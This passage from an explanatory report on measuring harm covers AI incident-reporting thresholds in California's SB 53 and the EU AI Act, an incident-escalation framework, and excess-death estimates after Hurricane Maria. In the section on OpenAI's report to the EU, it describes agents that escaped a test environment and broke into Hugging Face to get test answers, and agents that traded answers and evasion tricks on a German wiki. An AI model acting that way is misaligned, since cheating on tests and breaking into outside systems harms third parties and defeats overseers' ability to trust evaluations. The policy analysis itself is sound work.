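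The best reply is that the asbestos case counts against one choice of baseline, not against subtracting a baseline at all. A comparison with the tools of 2021 also measures marginal risk, and a careless rival can't change it by releasing a new model. The "absolute" measure in Anthropic's February report also works for the mines, because it is based on what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. If every owner exposed the worker as this one did, the worker would become ill, so the measure captures a harm that the five separate comparisons miss. It doesn't show, however, that closing only one mine wouldn't save the worker.

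## Reporting laws in California and the European Union

The clauses in the previous section let a company treat its own model as less harmful because a rival's model offers the same dangerous help. California largely ruled out that comparison in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires AI developers to report certain incidents to the state. California's main threshold for reporting starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries, while a single death can be enough under the European Union's AI Act. Neither law deals well with harm that builds up slowly across many users.

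### California's thresholds

SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

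1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

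A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

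The two figures equate one death or serious injury with $20 million of damage. That is between the $1 million per death implied by the scale in the survey of 272 experts and the very rough $100 million implied by OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The law also sets different thresholds for different kinds of incident. If a model escapes control and injures one person, the developer has to report it. But if a model gives a poisoner expert help and 40 people die, as many as in the invented case A, the developer probably does not have to report it unless at least 11 others are seriously injured.

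### A baseline without AI

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find publicly, in a "substantially similar form", from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The law therefore uses a counterfactual baseline, the present world without such models. A developer cannot excuse its model's output by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same instructions.

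Unlike OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, this baseline has no fixed date, so it becomes more lenient as the amount of dangerous information in books, papers and websites grows. It may even come to include AI output indirectly. If someone posts a chatbot's instructions on a public website, a developer could argue that the website is a source other than a foundation model, and SB 53 does not settle whether it is.

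The exclusion is also all-or-nothing. A calculation of marginal risk would subtract the attacks that would have happened anyway, but developers don't estimate that number when applying the exclusion. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply to a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, even if human hackers could have done the same. It also doesn't affect reports of stolen weights or loss of control that lead to injury, because those categories don't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

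*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that New York's RAISE Act, as it now stands, and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. New York's original text differed, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that text as narrower than California's law because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

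### The European definition

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, is a *serious incident* if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
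- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition closely resembles the OECD's definition of a "serious incident", and it also has no baseline. The accident in case A would qualify. Each of case C's 60 extra deaths a year would also qualify if someone could trace it to the product.

Two separate reporting duties use this definition. Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadline starts when the provider establishes a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the first report may be incomplete. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) seeks to align with the OECD's work where possible. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 will probably apply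 to few systems before then.

The other duty, in Article 55, is already in force. It covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In serious cases, the Commission can also ask the provider to withdraw a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

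The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns "undue delay" into deadlines, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that signatories must consider near misses when they reassess a model's risks, but commit to reporting only serious incidents.

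### Ten incidents and eight criteria

To find out whether rules like these would catch real incidents, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a framework of their own and applied it to ten cases. The framework decides whether an incident needs an international response, so its results are not rulings on what California or the EU would require. It has eight criteria:

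1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No exclusion applies, such as existing exemptions for military uses.
3. The incident involves help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control. Any of these triggers escalation at once, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. The incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case assessors treat them as a group.
5. The harm belongs to a recognised category and reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale.
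6. Containing the harm requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

Depending on the answers, assessors escalate the incident, issue an alert to share information or offer support, or discard it.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
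| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severity of the group |
| Researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severity of the group |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
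| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not part of the cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, international spread and irreversibility |
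| A pro-Russian network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, international spread and irreversibility |

Whether AI counts as a cause of the school shooting depends on how "cause" is defined. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but Gomez and colleagues treat AI only as a possible means of detection. The OECD's reporting form has a "failure to act" option that might cover this case.

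The two escalations based on group severity are less certain than the table suggests. On the numerical scale, the Grok images and the psychological harm each scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any. Under the framework's rule, a 3 is not enough for escalation, and the scale has no rule for combining scores, so both escalations seem to depend on the assessors' judgement. Elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues put the images at level 4 to 5 in aggregate. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

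### How the laws miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues then compare their framework with the laws and identify four patterns that lead to missed cases.

A reporting law can err by waiting for confirmed harm when the danger is already visible. Under California's SB 53, only the deception category applies before anyone is hurt, yet a developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights and be unable to see what the thief does with them. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report a single case of smallpox. SB 53 leaves out slightly more than Gomez and colleagues describe, because they quote its definition for whistleblowers, which includes property damage from stolen weights. The definition for developers' reports includes only death and bodily injury.

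Another pattern is to assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image at level 2 or 3, so a reviewer who considered each image separately would miss how severe the harm was in total.

The third is to set a legal threshold that developers can't test in practice. To apply the EU's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what breaches it and work out how a breach would show up in its data. California's numerical thresholds are much easier to test, but many harms fall below them. For example, a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall short of both 50 serious injuries and $1 billion in damage.

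The last pattern is to apply rules designed for events to *standing conditions* such as case C, which have no single event to report. As an example, Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that roughly 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. They stress that a standing condition differs from an OECD hazard because the harm is already happening. But OpenAI's figure counts people at risk and does not show how many of them ChatGPT made worse.

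### Why one conversation can't answer the question

Gomez and colleagues argue that the counterfactual test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred "but for the AI", can't be answered for a single interaction. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100 would be hospitalised for psychosis in a normal year, and 120 are. If the chatbot prevented no cases, it caused 20. But unless something distinguishes those 20 patients from the rest, the chance that the chatbot caused any one of the 120 cases is 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. A reviewer who asked of each patient "would this probably have happened anyway?" would answer yes all 120 times and find no harm. The reviewer's answer would change only if the chatbot more than doubled the normal rate.

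Judging conversations individually makes the problem worse. If a user's delusions grew over 200 conversations, removing any one of them might have changed nothing. Each conversation would then have a harm of zero, just as each asbestos mine in the earlier example made no difference by itself.

California's law requires a material contribution to the harm, and the EU's accepts an indirect link. Neither explicitly requires showing that the harm would not have happened "but for" the AI, which is harder to establish than a material contribution when several causes would each have been enough. Still, a developer deciding whether a chatbot "led to" a hospital admission needs some idea of what would have happened without it, which only a comparison across many users can provide.

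### "A single incident"

Case C would fall outside California's definition even if the cause of every death were known. The product kills 5 extra people a month, or 300 in five years, but no single incident kills more than 50. An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a threshold of more than 100 people harmed through a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If a continuing failure to fix the product counted as a course of conduct, C would have crossed that threshold in its 21st month, provided it met the draft's other conditions. The enacted law halved the threshold but removed "scheme, or course of conduct", so the harm must come from a "single incident".

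The EU would miss C for a different reason. One death is enough to require a report there, but it may not be possible to attribute any particular death to the product. Removing the word "single" from California's law would therefore not be enough unless regulators could also detect the excess deaths.

### A tolerance for abnormal rates

Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud, compares its losses with a baseline and escalates when they exceed a set tolerance. For AI, they recommend first agreeing on standard categories of harm, then monitoring them continuously, and finally setting the tolerances. A sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase or a rate above a fixed limit would each trigger a report.

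The length of the counting period matters as much as the limit. Suppose case C's deaths come from a cause that would kill 25 of its users a month without the product. The monthly count would typically vary by about 5 (the square root of 25) by chance. If the tolerance is three times that variation, the alarm sounds above 40 deaths. C's 5 extra deaths raise the average to 30, which gives only about a 3% chance of an alarm in a given month. Over a year, the baseline is 300, the variation is about 17 and the limit is about 352. C's average is then 360, and the chance of an alarm rises to about 65%.

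But this works only if the baseline comes from before the product's launch or from similar people who don't use it. If the company used data from the product's first year, the baseline would already include the 60 extra deaths, and the alarm would sound only if C became more dangerous.

Gomez and colleagues also warn that developers will in effect set their own baselines if nobody agrees on common ones. As evidence, they note that OpenAI and Anthropic already measure different things. Anthropic looked for "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to undermine users' judgement, in 1.5 million conversations. It found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations and OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of people, so the two cannot be added or compared.

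The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), offer a partial model. According to Gomez and colleagues, the thresholds for a serious failure include:

- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- at least two EU member states affected
- a financial impact of more than €100,000

Firms must also add together related failures that share a root cause. These thresholds are much lower than California's and more precise than the AI Act's, but they wouldn't transfer directly to chatbots. The 500,000 users in OpenAI's estimate far exceed the threshold of 100,000 clients, but 0.07% is far below the 10% threshold. Once a harm is permanent and worldwide, the tests for duration and number of countries are always met. Gomez and colleagues accept that an alarm that never stops would be useless, so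 they want it to respond to abnormal changes.

### The case for narrow thresholds

Low thresholds could overwhelm regulators with reports. If OpenAI and other companies had to report every harmful conversation about suicide or self-harm, the estimated 4 million such conversations in 2025 would mean about 11,000 reports a day. BSA, a software industry group, argues that requiring a report for every minor malfunction would make the system "noisy, costly" and worse at finding serious incidents. It wants the EU to concentrate on harms that materially affect health or safety, disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously infringe fundamental rights.

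Numerical thresholds also make a company's duties predictable. A narrow threshold for incidents is easier to defend when officials can learn about lesser dangers in other ways. Besides reporting incidents, large developers must publish their safety frameworks under California's SB 53 and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

Arnold and Llerena reply that the government would learn little it did not already know from a law that covers only mass casualties or enormous damage. They would require short reports for a wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards, and reserve narrow thresholds for more burdensome disclosures. They also suggest periodic reports, which would reduce the cost. Periodic reports seem a better answer to BSA's objection than a higher threshold, because one monthly table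 of harm rates could replace thousands of separate reports and would suit standing conditions better.

### OpenAI's report to the EU

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026) thinks it did, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably didn't, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

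California's law does cover internal use, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach was reportable under it. Nobody was physically hurt, and it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A second case tests the severity threshold more directly. In the spring, OpenAI agents had left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, where they exchanged test answers and tricks for evading restrictions. Hennis compares the incident with each part of the EU definition and finds no clear match. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, there was no known breach of fundamental rights, and messages on a dormant wiki are hardly serious property damage.

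News reports conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report about the wiki. When reporters asked about it on 7 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said "We have indeed received an incident report", according to *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle. The Next Web, citing Reuters, also took the report to be about the wiki. But Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach, not the wiki. Regnier did not name the incident in the quoted words, so he may have meant the earlier report about the breach.

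In a third case, outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no incident report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

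The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. By early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies over agents that had broken into outside organisations, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the Commission opens the investigations, it will have to decide whether the Act's research exemption still applies when a model escapes a test and harms someone outside the company.

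## Disaster statistics: Hurricane Maria and the counting of excess deaths

To apply the reporting laws in California or the European Union, someone has to link particular deaths to an AI system. Governments face a similar task after a hurricane. When Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, officials linked 64 deaths to it. Researchers avoided having to link individual deaths to the storm by comparing all deaths on the island with the number expected without it. Their estimates of excess deaths range from about 1,100 to more than 5,000, mainly because they used different data, treated people who left the island differently, and stopped counting at different times.

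### How officials arrived at 64

The official toll includes only people whose death certificates name the hurricane as a cause, according to *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths*. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) write in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* that the island's Institute of Forensic Sciences also has to confirm each case, which means either bringing the body to San Juan or sending a medical examiner to it.

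US guidelines let doctors attribute a death to a storm if it results from unsafe conditions afterwards, such as the loss of medical care. In practice, officials counted only direct deaths, such as those from collapsing buildings, flying debris and drowning, according to George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*. The researchers interviewed 26 people about how the island certifies and registers deaths. Most doctors had no formal training in filling out death certificates. Some hesitated to blame the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective or because they feared legal liability. Staff at the death registry noticed that deaths were well above the usual 75 or so a day, but few of the certificates they checked mentioned the storm.

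If a dialysis patient died after a clinic lost power, the death certificate could correctly list kidney failure as the cause, and the official toll of 64 would not change. That toll therefore leaves out most indirect deaths, and it has no baseline or margin of error.

### Estimates from death records

A count of excess deaths doesn't depend on what doctors write about the cause. The basic calculation is

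excess deaths = observed deaths − (expected death rate × population).

Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard used a simpler version, with average numbers of deaths instead of rates. They used the island's records from January 2010 until the hurricane to estimate how many deaths to expect in each month. Penn State's *Death toll from Hurricane Maria estimated to be larger than previously thought* reports their estimates of 459 excess deaths in September, 564 in October and 116 in November, or 1,139 in total. By December, deaths had returned to the historical range.

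The expected numbers of deaths were 2,396 for September and 2,407 for October, according to Physician's Weekly. But Latino Rebels reported that Santos-Lozada and Howard called their estimate conservative because they used the upper 95% limit of the expected range. The effect was probably small, since subtracting the two expected numbers from the 5,921 deaths that George Washington University counted in those months gives an excess of 1,118, compared with the 1,023 that Santos-Lozada and Howard found. Their method also didn't account for people who left the island, because the average number of deaths in past years stays the same however many people leave.

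The governor of Puerto Rico commissioned the George Washington University study. Its researchers estimated expected deaths from records for July 2010 to August 2017, allowing for the long-term trend, the season, and the population's age, sex and local level of economic development. They also used travel data to estimate how many people had left, because a smaller population should have fewer deaths. The population fell about 8%, from 3,327,917 in mid-September 2017 to 3,048,173 in mid-February 2018.

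From September to February, the island recorded 16,608 deaths. The model predicted 13,633, which leaves an excess of 2,975, with a 95% interval of 2,658 to 3,290. The governor accepted this figure in place of the official count of 64, according to KFF Health News' *After The Hurricane, Enduring Pain*.

### An estimate from 38 deaths

The highest well-known estimate came from a survey led by Harvard researchers. In January and February 2018, Kishore and colleagues asked 3,299 randomly chosen households who had lived there in 2017, who had moved and who had died. The households had 9,522 members, of whom 38 died between the hurricane and the end of December.

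1. Setting aside 18 people who died before the storm leaves 9,504. Over 102 days, 38 deaths among them come to a yearly rate of 38 ÷ (9,504 × 102 ÷ 365), or 14.3 per 1,000.
2. The official rate for the same months of 2016 was about 8.8 per 1,000, so the excess rate is about 5.5.
3. Multiplying the excess rate by the island's population and by 102 ÷ 365 gives 4,645 excess deaths.

At the 2016 rate, about 23 people in the sample would have died in those 102 days. The estimate therefore depends on about 15 extra deaths, each representing roughly 320 on the whole island, which is why the 95% interval is so wide, from 793 to 8,498. The estimate also depends on the population figure used. The published result fits a population of about 3.03 million, the survey's own estimate. With the official 2016 population of 3.41 million, the same rates would give about 5,200.

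Kishore and colleagues think their estimate of 4,645 excess deaths is probably too low. The survey missed the deaths of people who lived alone, because no one was left in the household to report them. Adjusting for this raised the estimate to 5,740, with an interval of 1,506 to 9,889. They also counted missing people as alive.

The surveyed households reported only 18 deaths for the nearly nine months before the hurricane, when the 2016 rate would predict about 60. The count after the hurricane may also be too low if they forgot or left out deaths, but it is too high if they remembered some earlier deaths as happening after the storm. The sample was also older than the overall population, which would raise its death rate even without a hurricane.

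| Estimate | Deaths | Baseline | People who left | End of count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | 64 | None | Not applicable | No fixed date | None |
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | 1,139 | January 2010 until the hurricane | No adjustment | December 2017 | Upper limit used as the baseline |
| George Washington University | 2,975 | July 2010 to August 2017 | Subtracted from the population | February 2018 | 2,658–3,290 |
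| Kishore and colleagues | 4,645 | Same months of 2016 | Households reported members who had moved | December 2017 | 793–8,498 |

The last two estimates conflict less than they appear to. George Washington University's figure through the end of December is 2,098, which is well inside the survey's interval.

### Changing one input at a time

*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the George Washington University study, also reports the result without the adjustment for people who left. This result and the totals for earlier end dates show how much the estimate depends on the adjustment and on the end date.

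| Change to the calculation | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,608 | 13,633 | 2,975 |
| Ignore the people who left | 16,608 | 15,417 | 1,191 |
| Stop at the end of December | 11,375 | 9,277 | 2,098 |
| Stop at the end of October | 5,921 | 4,650 | 1,271 |

Ignoring the people who left lowers the estimate of excess deaths by 60%. The 95% interval for the lower estimate is 836 to 1,544, far below the interval for 2,975. Each interval covers the statistical uncertainty for a given population, but not the uncertainty about which population is right.

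The fall in population alone also doesn't explain the full adjustment. Even if the population had been 8% smaller for all six months, expected deaths would have fallen from 15,417 to about 14,200, leaving an excess of about 2,400. The rest must come from other parts of the model, such as how it accounts for the age and location of those who stayed. A reader might therefore trust the direction of the adjustment more than its exact size.

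The choice of baseline years seems to matter less. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, used only the previous year. They found 18,510 deaths from 13 September 2017 to 31 March 2018, 1,650 more than the 16,860 in the same period a year earlier. At the previous year's daily average, about 15,260 people would have died from September to February, which would make the excess for those months about 1,350. That is close to the 1,191 that Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found when they also ignored departures.

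The excess in Cowan and colleagues' figures also rises after adjusting for the smaller population. The death rate rose from 501 to 568 per 100,000 people. Applying the old rate to the new population gives about 16,330 expected deaths and an excess of about 2,180. They also cite a review of the Maria studies that gives some support to the figure of 2,975. It concluded that, after accounting for people leaving the island, 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths may have occurred by early spring 2018.

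All of these totals leave out people who fled to the US mainland and died there. University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria* reports an estimated 514 such deaths. Adding them would raise the total of 2,975 to 3,489. Totals that subtract people from the population when they leave, without counting their excess deaths elsewhere, measure deaths on the island rather than among everyone the storm affected.

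A smaller problem is that George Washington University's count begins on 1 September, 19 days before Maria. Hurricane Irma damaged the island early that month and may have caused some of the excess deaths.

### Where Maria ranks

Scientific American's *Hurricane Maria Contributed to Nearly 5,000 Deaths, Researchers Say* gives death tolls for three other US hurricanes: 8,000 for Galveston in 1900, 2,500 for Lake Okeechobee in 1928 and 1,800 for Katrina in 2005. Maria ranks last of the four if its toll is put at 64 or 1,139. By George Washington University's method, it ranks third if the count stops in December and second if it continues to February.

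Even the second place is uncertain, because the other three tolls, unlike Maria's, are not estimates of excess deaths. If researchers recounted the deaths from Katrina or Okeechobee the same way, those tolls might rise too.

### Counting for 15 years

Every estimate of Maria's death toll covers about six months or less. In *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, Young and Hsiang (2024) looked for deaths over the 20 years after each of the 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that affected the mainland United States from 1930 to 2015. They estimated that an average storm leads to between 7,170 and 11,430 excess deaths, compared with the official average of 24.

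Young and Hsiang compared each state with itself before and after a storm, because there is no identical state without storms to compare it with. For each storm, they estimated the average wind speed over the state's land area. They looked for changes in the state's monthly death rate, while accounting for temperature, seasonal patterns, long-term trends and events that affected the whole country. Since the effects of earlier storms may continue when a new one arrives, their model also separated the overlapping effects.

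Death rates stayed higher for 172 months after a storm, or a little over 14 years. Each metre per second of average wind speed led to about 5.4 extra deaths per 100,000 people over that time. A typical storm brought average winds of 6.9 metres per second and so led to 37 extra deaths per 100,000. The monthly effect was small, at 13 extra deaths per state on average, and it peaked nearly six years after the storm.

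Young and Hsiang published a curve that approximates the monthly effect on deaths. Summing it over a shorter period shows how few of the estimated deaths a study of that length would find.

| Counting stops after | Share of all excess deaths | Deaths from an average storm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8% | 200–320 |
| 1 year | 6% | 430–690 |
| 5 years | 39% | 2,800–4,500 |
| 10 years | 83% | 6,000–9,500 |
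| 172 months | 100% | 7,170–11,430 |

By contrast, *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* counts deaths only in the month of a storm and the month after. If deaths followed Young and Hsiang's curve, those two months would include about 1% of the total.

Young and Hsiang write that they first took the result for a calculation error. They checked it by randomly shuffling the storms between states and dates in four different ways and running the model again. The model found no effect on deaths from the shuffled storms, which is good evidence that it doesn't produce false effects. The estimate for the real storms is still imprecise. The range of 7,170 to 11,430 reflects only different versions of the model. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 9.0 extra deaths per 100,000 for each metre per second, so the true effect could be a third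 of the main estimate.

The journal's referees raised other objections in the published *Peer Review File*. One disputed the assumption that storms strike at random, since June in Texas is not interchangeable with August in North Carolina. The model allows for each state's usual seasons, which partly answers this objection. The same referee worried about statewide averages, because a storm that devastates the coast of North Carolina may barely touch the west of the state. The referee asked for a check with county data from the 1980s onwards. Young and Hsiang kept to state data because county records don't go back far enough to study 20-year effects.

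Another referee praised the work as ground-breaking but wanted to know what people had died of. Almost 59% of the excess deaths fall under "other" causes, a group that includes diabetes, suicide and sudden infant death. Young and Hsiang suggest several explanations, such as families spending their savings on repairs instead of health care, but don't test them. The referee also noted that the study does not track people who move to another state, and thought this would make the estimate too low.

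Maria fits the curve badly. If its first six months accounted for only 2.8% of its deaths, the total would exceed 100,000, or about 3% of the island's population. This is a reason not to apply the curve to a single disaster, but it doesn't refute the average, because Puerto Rico was not in the study and Maria was an exceptional storm.

Counting deaths for 15 years after a storm also changes who is included among its victims. Young and Hsiang estimate that 99% of the infants who died because of a storm did so more than 21 months after it, which means they had not been conceived when it struck. A count limited to people alive at the time of the storm would omit these infants.

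### How Germany changed places

A faulty baseline can also change how countries rank by excess deaths. In May 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, or 116 per 100,000 people a year. This rate was higher than in the United Kingdom, France or Sweden, a comparison the World Socialist Web Site (2022) used to attack Germany's pandemic policy.

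Nature's *COVID death tolls* (2022) reports that the researchers acknowledged a mistake within weeks. They cut the estimate for Germany by 37%, to 122,000. Germany's rate fell to about 73 per 100,000 a year, below those of the United Kingdom and Spain, according to the University of Washington, where team leader Jon Wakefield works. Sweden's rate rose from 55.8 to 66.1, according to The Asia Business Daily. Germany's rate had appeared to be more than twice Sweden's, but the corrected rates differed by only about a tenth.

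The error was in the WHO model's estimate of expected deaths, not in the count of deaths during the pandemic. According to DocCheck, the estimate followed the 2019 figures too closely instead of the medium-term trend. The researchers had also adjusted Germany's data for under-reporting, although the country keeps detailed death records.

A hypothetical example shows how large such an error can be. Suppose a country had 100,000, 102,000, 104,000, 106,000 and 104,000 deaths in the five years before a pandemic, then 110,000 and 112,000 in the next two. A straight line through the five earlier years predicts 214,800 deaths for the two pandemic years, so the excess is 7,200. A curve that continues the drop of the last year, which was mild, predicts 102,000 and then 100,000, so the excess is 20,000, nearly three times as large.

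The correction lowered the world total only slightly, from 14.9 million to 14.8 million, a figure that Science Media Center Germany reports from the updated study. An error that barely changes the total can still change how countries rank.

### What gets into a disaster database

Excess-death studies are too slow and too rare to cover every disaster, so international comparisons often use simpler records. EM-DAT, a database that researchers at the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium have run since 1988, covers disasters around the world. According to EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event must meet at least one of these conditions:

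- at least ten deaths, including missing people
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless
- a call for international assistance or an emergency declaration

EM-DAT uses "affected" in the narrow sense for people who need immediate help during an emergency, and also counts the injured and the homeless toward its threshold of 100. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* objects that the "period of emergency" is usually a political definition and that the numbers 10 and 100 are arbitrary. If lightning killed nine people in a village of 90, and the village managed with help from nearby, the event would not qualify, even though a tenth of its inhabitants had died. A hundred such strikes would kill 900 people, and EM-DAT would include none of those deaths.

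EM-DAT's conditions determine whether an event enters the database but don't measure its severity, so Maria would qualify with 64 deaths or with 4,645. EM-DAT also defines a disaster as an event that overwhelms local capacity, which is similar to the OECD's definition of an AI "disaster". EM-DAT describes disasters as "unforeseen and often sudden", but a slow one such as a drought can still enter if a government declares an emergency or asks for help.

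Slow harms without an emergency are harder to include in the database. The accident in case A would qualify, but case C, a standing condition, would not, because nobody would declare an emergency over it. The later deaths that Young and Hsiang attribute to cyclones are also hard to include. A storm can enter the database because people drowned, but nobody would add a death from heart disease nine years later.

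### What an excess-death estimate requires

The method needs complete records of deaths. Puerto Rico had them even after the hurricane, though the average delay between a death and its registration rose from 12 days to 17, according to George Washington University. An estimate made too early would therefore have missed some deaths. Many countries lack such records. For almost half of them, the WHO's researchers could not estimate excess deaths with much certainty, according to Science Media Center Germany. Researchers can use a household survey instead, but the wide interval from the Harvard survey shows how imprecise the result can be.

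The past also has to be a fair guide to what would have happened without the disaster. Puerto Rico had an epidemic of chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, in 2014 and 2015. *Excess Mortality and Causes Associated with Chikungunya, Puerto Rico, 2014–2015* measured the deaths from it against a baseline of 2010 to 2013. The long baselines for Maria include the epidemic years. Extra deaths in those years tend to raise the number expected for 2017, which would make the hurricane look slightly less deadly.

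Finally, the harm has to be large enough to stand out from ordinary variation in deaths. George Washington University's interval extends about 316 deaths on either side of its estimate, so the same method could not have detected the storm's effect if Maria had killed only 64 people. In that case, the death certificates would have been the better source.

The same limit makes case C almost impossible to detect from total deaths. At Puerto Rico's 2016 death rate, C's 10 million users would have about 88,000 deaths a year from all causes. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 300 (the square root of 88,000), so 60 extra deaths would be too few to distinguish from chance variation. Counting for longer helps only slowly, because the variation grows too. The expected excess would take more than 90 years to reach the usual 95% threshold.

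A rater who counts deaths from a single cause can detect a much smaller increase than one who counts all deaths, as in the earlier example of an alarm for C, but has to know which cause to watch. After Maria, Cowan and colleagues found more than 100 extra deaths from each of six causes, including heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and sepsis.

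## Insurance: loss measured against what would have been earned

Business-interruption insurance pays a firm for the income it loses when an event such as a fire or a flood stops it trading. The insurer has to estimate what the firm would have earned without the event, much as researchers estimated how many Puerto Ricans would have died without Hurricane Maria. English courts have disagreed about what "without the event" means. In 2010 the High Court upheld an estimate of what a hurricane-damaged hotel in New Orleans would have earned if the hotel had been undamaged but the city still devastated. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the estimate should have assumed the hurricanes never happened, which can make a payment several times larger.

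### From last year's sales to this year's loss

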